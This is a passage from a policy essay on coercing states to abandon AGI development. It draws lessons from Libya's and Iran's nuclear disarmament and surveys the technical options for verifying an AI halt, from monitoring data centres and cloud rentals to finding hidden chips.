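Pauly says that Britain broke its written commitment and the United States broke its 2003 assurance. The case against Britain is strong given the text of its letter, although a lawyer could argue that the letter did not cover force the Security Council had authorised. The case against the United States depends on what its assurance covered. Blair and Bush had promised better relations in return for disarmament. They had not promised to stand aside if Gaddafi massacred Libyans, and nobody attacked him for disarming or for cheating.

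Participants' memoirs support the view that the intervention had a separate cause. They describe a debate about an imminent massacre and democracy in the Middle East, in which Gaddafi's disarmament hardly came up. President Obama recalls that a few younger staff members worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, and then the discussion moved on. William Burns, who had negotiated with Libya, credits Gaddafi with keeping his side of the nuclear deal.

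So the intervention was not a planned betrayal, but this gives a future target little reassurance. In the earlier bargaining model, *a* is the probability of punishment after compliance, whatever the reason for the punishment. A target can look for signs that a coercer is planning to cheat, but it cannot guard against a later government that breaks a promise because its officials are not thinking about it.

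Gaddafi had foreseen roughly this outcome. His son Saif al-Islam said that one of his father's hardest considerations was that disarming might make it easier for Western powers to support an uprising, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. It is doubtful that keeping the programme would have saved him. The programme faced serious technical difficulties, and Libya had not assembled most of the centrifuges it had ordered, so the country might well have had no bomb by 2011. A target state a year from AGI would be giving up a programme much closer to completion.

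According to the Wilson Center, the main lesson North Korea says it drew from Libya is that giving up a nuclear programme leaves an isolated regime open to overthrow with American support. North Korea already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep them, so this may be partly an excuse. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, publicly mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for packing up his nuclear equipment and sending it to the West. Yet Iran made a nuclear deal with the United States four years later, after Khamenei had seen what happened to Gaddafi.

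### Iran's partial halt in 2003

Around 2000, Iran's leaders approved a secret plan to build five nuclear warheads. In August 2002 the world learned that Iran was also building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The next spring American forces overran Iraq, which left American troops on two of Iran's borders.

In October 2003 Iran suspended enrichment and accepted wider inspections in talks with Britain, France and Germany. It also secretly closed the organisation that was designing nuclear warheads. Iran made these concessions without any American promise of restraint. Washington received a letter through Swiss diplomats, apparently from the Iranian government, with an offer to discuss the nuclear programme and a request that the United States not interfere in Iran's political system. The Bush administration did not reply. Pauly accepts that his theory cannot explain why Iran conceded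 so much without an American assurance.

His explanation for what Iran kept is more persuasive. Iranian documents that Israel stole in 2018 indicate that officials were ordered to conceal weapons work as well as halt it. They split the remaining research into a covert part and an open part, such as work on neutron generators, that could be given civilian explanations. The IAEA later concluded that computer modelling of a nuclear explosive had continued until 2009. In 2007, American intelligence had judged with high confidence that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003, but it was less confident about whether Iran was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons.

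A state given an ultimatum to abandon AGI development could respond much as Iran did. It could close its largest training projects, move the researchers to universities and describe their work as ordinary computer science. This work could be harder to detect than Iran's, because Iran's weapons designers still needed enriched uranium, which inspectors could watch for.

Iran's talks with the three European governments failed in 2005, partly because the United States did not take part. Iran had little reason to make further concessions to governments that could not make commitments for the United States, the country most likely to attack it.

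### The 2015 deal

By 2012 sanctions had cut Iran off from much of the world's banking system, and its oil exports were falling steeply. The United States had also developed a bomb that could threaten Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and had openly prepared for air strikes. Secret talks began in Oman that summer. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

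Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, ship nearly all its enriched stock abroad and redesign a reactor so it could not easily produce plutonium for bombs. Inspectors would monitor uranium from the mills onwards, as well as the supply of nuclear equipment. In return, the other governments would lift the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear programme.

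Identifying those sanctions was difficult because over three decades the United States had penalised Iran for its nuclear work, its missiles, its support for terrorism and its treatment of its own people, often through the same banks and companies. The Iranians feared that Washington would lift a sanction and reimpose it under another name. The negotiators attached lists of the people and companies that would get relief, and made relabelling a nuclear sanction a violation of the deal. They also replaced the UN resolutions, which had mixed nuclear and missile restrictions, with a new one. American officials stretched the definition of "nuclear-related" to reconnect Iran's central bank to the international payments system, although the formal reason for sanctioning the bank was money laundering.

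The Obama administration tried to keep two potential spoilers, Israel and Congress, from undermining the nuclear deal with Iran. It withheld the refuelling aircraft and heavy bombs that Israel would have needed for an effective strike, and sent so many senior officials to visit that Israel could hardly attack without embarrassing one of them. It also negotiated a law with Congress under which only two-thirds majorities in both chambers could block the deal. Forty-seven Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The administration could do little about that possibility, but told the Iranians that American agreements usually survive a change of government and that a president who abandoned this one would face criticism from the rest of the world.

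The governments had also agreed not to demand a full confession. Iran still denied ever trying to build a bomb, and the Americans let this pass because they already knew about most of the work from their own intelligence. When IAEA inspectors visited a suspected test site at Parchin in September 2015, they found a refurbished building with no test chamber, and their samples contradicted Iran's account of its use. The agency concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons effort until 2003, and it found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

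Iran's past weapons research mattered less as long as inspectors controlled its uranium, because a warhead design is useless without fissile material. Accepting an incomplete history of past work would be riskier with AI, because a project that produced a powerful model may have left behind a working copy of the weights.

### Compliance without relief

Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, count its installed centrifuges and watch its declared plants. They could not prove that Iran had no secret plant, but by monitoring the supply of uranium and centrifuge parts they made one much harder to build. From January 2016 the IAEA reported regularly that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, except that it twice briefly and slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The Trump administration itself certified Iran's compliance to Congress in 2017.

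In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and reimposed the sanctions, although Iran was meeting its terms. His administration wanted Iran to meet twelve demands, which also covered missiles and Iran's conduct in the region. It did not accuse Iran of secretly enriching uranium. Bolton, by now national security adviser, complained that the deal had not ended Iran's nuclear ambitions, its missile tests or its support for terrorism. Critics could fairly say that the agreement had never covered most of these things and that several of its limits would expire, but these were complaints about the terms rather than about Iran's compliance.

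A coercive demand depends on the coercer believing that the target has complied and on the target believing that compliance will protect it. When the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, it had good evidence that Iran had complied, but Iran's fear that compliance would not protect it proved correct. Better inspections would have made no difference. The punishment was economic, which is easier to survive and reverse than an air attack, but Iran lost most of what it had received in exchange for its centrifuges.

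Pauly treats the sanctions as a rough natural experiment. Iran negotiated in 2013–15, when its oil exports fell to just over a million barrels a day. Exports fell to that level again in mid-2018 and dropped below half a million in 2020, yet this time Iran conceded nothing and gradually began to exceed the deal's limits. The sanctions were at least as painful as before, but the assurance was worse. The comparison isn't clean, because Trump also demanded much more than Obama had, and a target may refuse larger demands however much it trusts the coercer.

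By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from the 90% typical of weapons. It also restricted monitoring, so inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges it had built. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. One American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make". A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades may be able to make a longer-lasting promise, though nothing would enforce it.

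### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the twelve-day war that followed. By then Iran's enrichment was far outside the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, and the day before the attack the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The strikes are therefore poor evidence that coercers attack states that comply. They do show that a military attack can destroy the evidence a later settlement would need.

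Before the bombing, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the war began and had to cancel, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. It had also been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of 60% enriched uranium, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month.

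The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei and other senior officials. They also hit nuclear facilities during the war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June, the United States and Iran agreed on an interim memorandum. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

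American forces attacked Iran on two days in early July, though an official insisted that Washington was still committed to negotiating, according to *US-Iran war* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. Within days the United States was reportedly demanding that Iran hand over its enriched uranium, according to i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026). The memorandum's words "at minimum" may have allowed for this demand, but to Iran it would still have looked like a larger one, made after American attacks and only a few weeks after the first agreement.

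Trump said in November that further attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). This was a conditional assurance of the kind Pauly recommends. But American forces had carried out new strikes only days earlier, while mediators were passing proposals between the two sides (Euronews, *Qatar sees 'hope' for US-Iran deal as proposals exchanged in real time*, 2026).

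Iran told the IAEA that month that it could not discuss renewed monitoring while Trump was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to prevent anyone from exploiting what inspectors learned. Iran had let inspectors into its Bushehr power reactor in September, but not back into the bombed sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

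Both accounts of Iran's refusal are plausible. A government that expected more air strikes would not want inspectors to establish where its uranium was, and neither would a government that planned to build a bomb with it. The coercers can't tell which kind of government they are dealing with, and Iran says it will not grant the access that might settle the question while it is under threat. As of early December, the war showed no sign of ending. The two governments had no direct talks planned, mainly because Iran was insisting on preconditions, according to *Scoop* (Ravid, 2026).

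### How much risk a target will accept

Gaddafi disarmed without the non-aggression pact he wanted. Khamenei approved the 2015 nuclear deal only months after warning his officials not to trust American promises. Neither man needed to be sure he was safe before complying, so imperfect assurance does not by itself make a threat fail.

Pauly's own judgements about Iran allow a closer look at how much assurance mattered:

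| Period | Credibility of the threat | Credibility of the assurance | Iran's concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | High | Low | Partial |
| 2006 | Medium | Low | None |
| 2009–11 | Medium | Low | None |
| 2012–15 | High | High | Substantial |
| 2017–18 | High | Low | None |
| After 2018 | High | Lower | None |

Iran made its largest concessions in the only period when Pauly rates both the threat and the assurance as high. That fits his argument, but it is a single success, and he rated each period knowing how it ended. The United States had also stopped insisting that Iran end all enrichment, and Iran had elected a president who campaigned on sanctions relief. Pauly replies that Iran had known since 2006 that it would probably keep some enrichment, and that the secret talks began before the election. The concessions of 2003 are harder for him to explain, because they suggest that a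 frightened government may give something up without reassurance while hiding whatever it thinks it will need later.

The two bargains also required the targets to give up less than abandoning AGI would. Libya gave up equipment it could barely operate in exchange for an end to sanctions that had crippled its oil industry. In the earlier model, V was small. Iran gave up more, but it kept its scientists, its knowledge and a third of its centrifuges. When the United States withdrew, Iran could rebuild the programme in stages and use each stage to press for sanctions relief. Because a broken promise would set it back only a few years, Iran could rely on a promise it doubted.

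An AI target could protect itself in the same way by switching off its chips and keeping its weights and researchers, but it could restart much faster. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough nuclear explosive for a bomb, which would leave time to detect the attempt and destroy the facilities. A halted AI project with its weights and chips intact might need only days to resume. Even monthly checks, which the IAEA prescribes for highly enriched uranium, would then come too late. A coercer that insisted on a year's warning would have to demand that the target give up nearly all of the kind of capability that had made the risk tolerable for Iran.

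## Technical studies of known data centres and rented cloud computing

Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but inspectors in a state that had halted AI development would have to establish what its computers were doing. They could easily confirm that computers were off, but it would be very hard to determine what running computers were being used for.

### Chips switched off and watched

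The simplest way to prove that a data centre is not training models is to cut its power. The target lists its chips, inspectors count them, and technicians disconnect the supply. Inspectors then seal the racks and install cameras and electricity meters. They don't need to see any code, data or model weights, because chips cannot train a model without power. If the target restarted the site, the meters would show it almost at once but could not stop it.

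*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on interviews with 18 experts, treats switching off data centres as an emergency measure that inspectors could demand while they investigated a suspected violation. A shutdown would assure them that no violation was under way in the data centres they knew about, but at a high economic cost. If renting an H100 chip costs about $2 an hour, the price the paper uses in another estimate, a site with 100,000 of them would forgo roughly $4.8 million a day, or $1.75 billion a year, before counting any losses to the businesses that relied on it.

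A target that closed all its large sites would therefore lose its AI industry as well as its AGI programme. In the earlier bargaining model, this raises V, the value of what the target gives up, so the target has most reason to refuse the halt that is easiest to prove.

The target might ask to keep some chips running. Baker and colleagues mention proposals to lock chips into small fixed groups that could serve customers but would be impractical for training. Someone would first have to build that hardware, and it might still not prevent training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, the locks would have to restrict communication between groups very tightly.

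### How inspectors could check running chips

If the chips stay on, the target has to show that they are running existing models for customers and not training new ones. Baker and colleagues divide this into several claims for inspectors to test: the target described the work on its chips truthfully, that work complies with the rule, its known data centres did nothing else, and it has no unknown data centres. The system is only as reliable as its weakest test, because a target that cheated would violate whichever claim inspectors were least able to check.

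For known data centres, the target would first declare every large job, including the model, code and data it used. Inspectors would then need a record of what actually happened that the target could not edit. Network taps, devices attached to the cables, could supply one by copying the data that passes between servers or in and out of the building. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so the taps would have to sample the traffic or process it on the spot.

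The traffic would also contain customers' conversations and the developer's secrets, so inspectors would receive only hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate it, and any change to the file produces a different hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the hash. The target would keep the files, and handing over the hashes would commit it to those records before it knew which ones inspectors would ask to test.

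Inspectors would then pick records at random, and the target would load them into a small, isolated cluster guarded by both sides. The cluster would compare the records with the hashes and run the work again. To test a training run, it would start from one saved version of the model, repeat the training up to the next saved version, and check whether the results matched. To test a model serving customers, it would give the model the same prompts and compare the answers. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the cluster.

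Sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. If 1% of the records were false and the test recognised every false record, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But a larger sample doesn't help if false records can pass the test. Researchers have proposed further tests to expose invented training histories, such as requiring the developer to train on its data in a random order it did not choose. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments with these tests. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates new training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

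Even a perfect match would show only that the declared work took place. To show that the chips did nothing else, inspectors would have to account for their time:

unexplained chip time = total chip time − chip time needed for the declared work

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of the chips' time over several months. The other 5% equals 5,000 chips running the whole time. Baker and colleagues class thousands of high-end chips running for several months as large-scale use, so a modest measurement error at one site could be as large as a project that inspectors needed to find. In a country with two million chips, a 1% error would equal 20,000 chips.

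Errors of this size are likely because inspectors would have to infer how hard the chips were working from power use and other outside measurements. A chip may achieve anything from less than 1% to around 90% of its maximum rate of arithmetic, depending on the job and the quality of the programming, and inspectors cannot easily derive the figure from its power use. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements best suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. A coercer afraid of a single surviving project would tolerate very little, and even less as algorithms improved.

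Inspectors checking a halt might need less detail, since they would mainly have to distinguish training from running existing models. The two usually differ in power use and network traffic. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that measuring the totals of these would expose covert development by a hostile state. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. Inspectors could answer many more questions with that evidence, but they would need much more equipment inside the target's data centres.

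### Which parts exist

Chips can already produce some evidence about themselves. Nvidia and other makers sell chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and receive a signed result without seeing each other's data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used this feature in a pilot with the developer Anthropic to test AI models confidentially.

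This probably would not withstand a government with physical control of the chips. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Makers cannot repair many hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Much of the recent work therefore relies on separate devices that technicians could add to existing data centres.

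*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for one such device for the recording step. It would hash everything that entered or left a data centre. The target would fear that the device was sending out secrets along with the hashes, while the inspectors would fear that the target had tampered with it. The design therefore uses an optical splitter, a passive component that sends the same light down two fibres. The target could read everything that went to the inspectors and recalculate the hashes, but could not alter the inspectors' copy. Where the device needed random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine them so that neither side controlled the result.

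The designers expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. They leave it to others to re-run samples, guard the building and search for hidden chips. The device would make it harder to send out the results of forbidden work but would not directly prevent the work. This may be nearly as good as prevention for an ordinary company that sells access to its models, but it is less reassuring when the suspect is a government that controls the building.

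| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Watching chips that are switched off | Meters, seals and cameras exist |
| Signed reports from the chips themselves | On sale, but probably not secure against a hostile state |
| Hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre | Detailed design published in April 2026 |
| Re-running samples of training | Small experiments, with incomplete defences against false records |
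| Proving from traffic inside the data centre that only the declared work ran | Unsolved research problem |
| Accounting for all chip time | Proposal, with no reliable way yet to infer work from power use |
| A testing cluster that both states guard | Proposal |

### How long the rest would take

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, or "within a few years", as they put it elsewhere. They think this would not depend on speculative advances. States would have to install simple, purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and set up a data centre, verified by both sides, where they could test confidential records.

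Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. However, they expect that a state could get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress, and they give no date for that. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, and a large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI, for example, credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It is uncertain how many such people would talk to a foreign inspector while their own country was under threat.

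Other experts disagree more widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for verification hardware that two rival states could rely on. The most optimistic expert thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. Cankaya's design targets are that a system should take weeks or months to deploy and add less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware it monitors.

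These studies assume hostile states. Baker and colleagues consider a government that directs its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers to work together to deceive inspectors. They say this rules out most of the usual shortcuts in computer security, which depend on trusting at least one of those parties. Besides widely dispersed training, Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. Their conclusion that verification is possible is more convincing because they reached it under those assumptions.

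Still, both groups expect the inspected state to help build the system by admitting technicians, vetting equipment and agreeing on tests. A target might help willingly under a treaty it had negotiated, but nobody could finish the work before a sixty-day ultimatum expired.

### Computers rented in other countries

After a halt at home, the target's developers could still rent computing power abroad, directly or through a subsidiary, and divide the work among several providers. The UN board warns that renting in another jurisdiction can defeat verification based on where chips are or where suppliers shipped them. To prove that it had stopped, the target would need help from every country that hosted many chips, and it cannot order foreign governments to open their companies' records.

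If those governments agreed, the cloud providers would be well placed to check, because their billing records show how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers could use this data to recognise frontier training runs, and could compare the results with customers' descriptions of their work. They cite classifiers that identified ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a set of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves with fairly standard software, so the classifiers would probably do worse on real customers, and even worse on customers who were trying to look ordinary.

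In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) studied developers who split or modify their work to stay below a regulator's threshold. They tested a detection method against a range of possible adversaries, using assumptions they consider realistic about what cloud providers can do. They concluded that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", but also examined trends in AI computing that could make the method obsolete.

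This is encouraging for ordinary regulation, where the provider and the government are both looking for a dishonest customer. It applies less well to a rival state, which may own or control the provider. If a developer divides a project among providers in several countries, each has only part of the evidence, so somebody has to combine records that companies normally keep from competitors and governments from each other.

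Baker and colleagues raise the related problem of blame. When inspectors find a forbidden training run on rented chips, they may not know whether the provider took part or whether the customer's government approved. They suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, so that failing to report becomes a sign of complicity. This might work for a host country that wanted to stay out of the dispute. It would help less if the target state's own company had rented chips abroad without telling it. Even an honest target in that position would look to the coercer exactly like a state that had cheated.

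### Current rules on cloud customers and chip location

The UN board describes a possible international system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access. Current American law falls far short of such a system. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese customers can still rent them through the cloud, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, so a coercer could draw no conclusion from a provider's silence.

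Rules on chip location are further along. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they had been diverted. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Congress was still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026, and observers expected the final text in December. A House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that "periodic" need not mean random, and that a site expecting inspectors has time to prepare.

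The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

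Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its position. One of them told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met their standards for accuracy and security. These checks measure how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a trusted server and back. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But the researchers see serious limitations in pings, and CSET recommends adding a small number of physical inspections.

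These tools would help enforce export controls, where even partial success makes smuggling more expensive, but they would do much less to prove a halt. A ping can help show which country a chip is in, but not who is renting it or what it is computing. The proposed law also covers only chips that go abroad. If the United States were the target, a coercer would learn nothing from the law about chips in American data centres, and the reports on chips abroad would go to the American government.

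### False alarms

A failed test does not show what caused the failure. Two runs of the same calculation can give slightly different answers, because chips may carry out the steps in a different order and round the results differently. Baker and colleagues think engineers could remove this variation with little overhead when a model is answering prompts, though training is harder to reproduce exactly. According to Cankaya, a test can also fail because stray radiation flips a bit in memory or because the testing software contains mistakes.

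Even very rare errors would matter, since Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of jobs a day. If inspectors ran a million tests a day and one in a million failed by accident, an honest target would produce an average of one unexplained mismatch a day. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but routinely excusing mismatches as malfunctions would let a cheat use the same excuse. Cankaya cites the intelligence failure over Iraq as a warning, and wants the two sides to test the system thoroughly and agree beforehand on an investigation procedure that determines whether each failure was due to error or malice.

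Baker and colleagues describe how an investigation could escalate. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or staff more closely, then request access that the agreement would not normally allow. They could then demand that the target switch off some of its chips, and the states enforcing the agreement could impose a partial penalty. Switching off chips would let an honest target quickly give strong evidence, at least about those chips, while slower checks continued.

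In the earlier bargaining example, a target would still do better by complying if a coercer willing to use force attacked fewer than one in three honest targets because of false alarms. Staying below that rate may be hard when there are mismatches every week, because the rate then depends more on the coercer's patience than on the equipment. A coercer with missiles on alert and a deadline approaching may have little patience.

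### Inspections under threat

Both states in a negotiated treaty usually want it to last. Cankaya's design relies on this by assuming that a cheating state wants to stay undetected. Such a state will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds what it expects to gain. Under an ultimatum, a target that expects to be attacked anyway has little more to lose by being caught, so the same monitoring equipment would deter it much less.

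The target would also have reason to fear the equipment. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, and that the target watch the devices being made and take some of them apart. The target would be attaching hardware to its most valuable computers at the demand of a state threatening to destroy them, so it would want to check very carefully, and the coercer could see the time this took as stalling.

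Hashes and isolated testing clusters would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but only for information such as code and model weights, not for the locations of data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that the risk of attack did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and they suggest deterrence and physical protection as remedies. The comparison helps up to a point, especially for a nuclear-armed target whose larger sites are visible to satellites anyway. But the two superpowers disclosed their bases under agreements that bound both of them, and neither had just threatened to bomb the other's bases to force the disclosure.

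Third-party inspectors could make the target less afraid of spying. But Baker and colleagues expect them to take longer to organise and to lack the intelligence services of a major state. AI agents might also do some of the auditing, since operators could wipe an agent's memory of confidential material afterwards, but both states would have to trust the agent.

The target's best course might be to switch off its data centres first and restart them in stages as engineers installed the monitoring equipment. This would let it show compliance by the deadline and give it some prospect of recovering its industry. But the coercer would decide when each stage was good enough, and it would lose little by waiting, while the target lost millions of dollars a day at every large site. Iraq was in a similar position under sanctions in the 1990s.

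## Technical studies of hidden chips and secret projects

Monitoring equipment covers only the buildings where it has been installed. A target that had opened every declared data centre would still have to convince the coercer that it had no others. An honest search that found nothing would lower the coercer's suspicion, but less so if searchers could have missed a large project.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent prohibited uses of monitored chips, make sure new chips go to monitored buildings, and find existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

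### How much computing power is unaccounted for

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten call these 20.2 million chips, but *Largest AI Data Center* makes clear that the figure counts H100-equivalents. They report that public research had placed 15% of the total in identified facilities and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned it. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million was in China and 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this too, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

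The 15% figure is already out of date. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff look for data centres in news reports, company statements, building permits and satellite pictures, according to its *Methodology*. They had located 26% of the world's AI computing power by the end of March 2026 and 46% by 3 December, though they think the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. They did this without the power to enter buildings or demand records. But they looked for the largest sites first, mostly in the United States, and the owners were not hiding from an attack. Much of what they haven't located is probably in ordinary data centres they haven't listed yet.

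Knowing who owns 15.7 million of the chips is less reassuring when the suspect is a state. A purchase record doesn't show where a chip is now, and a government could order a well-known company to leave some of its chips off the declaration. Inspectors would then face the same subtraction problem as in Iraq. Suppose a company had bought two million chips and reported that 5% had failed and been scrapped. Unless it had kept the broken chips, inspectors could not tell whether those 100,000 had been scrapped or were sitting in a warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten's upper limit of a million is therefore reasonable for a private group that has to buy chips secretly, but a government can hide chips that it or its companies bought openly.

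### What satellites can see

Satellites cannot see chips, so analysts look for the equipment that cools and powers them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Electricity | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
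| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 survey that probably missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. A 10 MW data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of the very large ones have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

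The claim that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 MW rests on one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested software that classifies satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is limited evidence and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The 10 MW threshold could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

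A coercer wouldn't need its own satellites, because it could buy commercial pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts their price at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million. The report concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city sites with no distinctive features. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that analysts would struggle to work out the number or type of chips from pictures.

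All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could generate its own electricity so that no utility recorded the demand, disconnect the training network from the internet, and build underground. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling machinery might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, and the operators could dampen the vibrations. Baker and colleagues add that searchers would struggle to find underwater data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

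Koopmanschap and Barten also stress how little research exists on concealment. In the earlier bargaining example, the coercer needed a search that would find about 74% of hidden projects before it could accept a clean result. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the chance of detecting a hidden site, whatever its size, so a coercer would have to guess how much a clean result should reassure it.

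Search methods also differ in how much help they need from the target. Satellites need none, but aircraft need permission to fly over the country, and checking electricity use requires the utilities' records. An honest target could offer both, which would strengthen its case considerably, since a site disguised as a warehouse might still use far more electricity than a real warehouse would.

### Why the search gets harder over time

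Koopmanschap and Barten's main argument concerns how well controls hold up when a dangerous project needs less computing power. Inspectors can cut the power to every chip in a monitored building, even if a violation would require only a few. Control over new chips is also fairly robust because few companies supply them. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether.

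Hidden chips are harder to find when a violation requires fewer of them. If it requires 10,000 H100-equivalents, searchers can concentrate on perhaps a thousand data centres, along with the smelters, cryptocurrency mines and chemical plants that use electricity in a similar way. If it requires only 100, they have to consider tens of thousands of data centres and millions of ordinary businesses. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and produce fewer documents.

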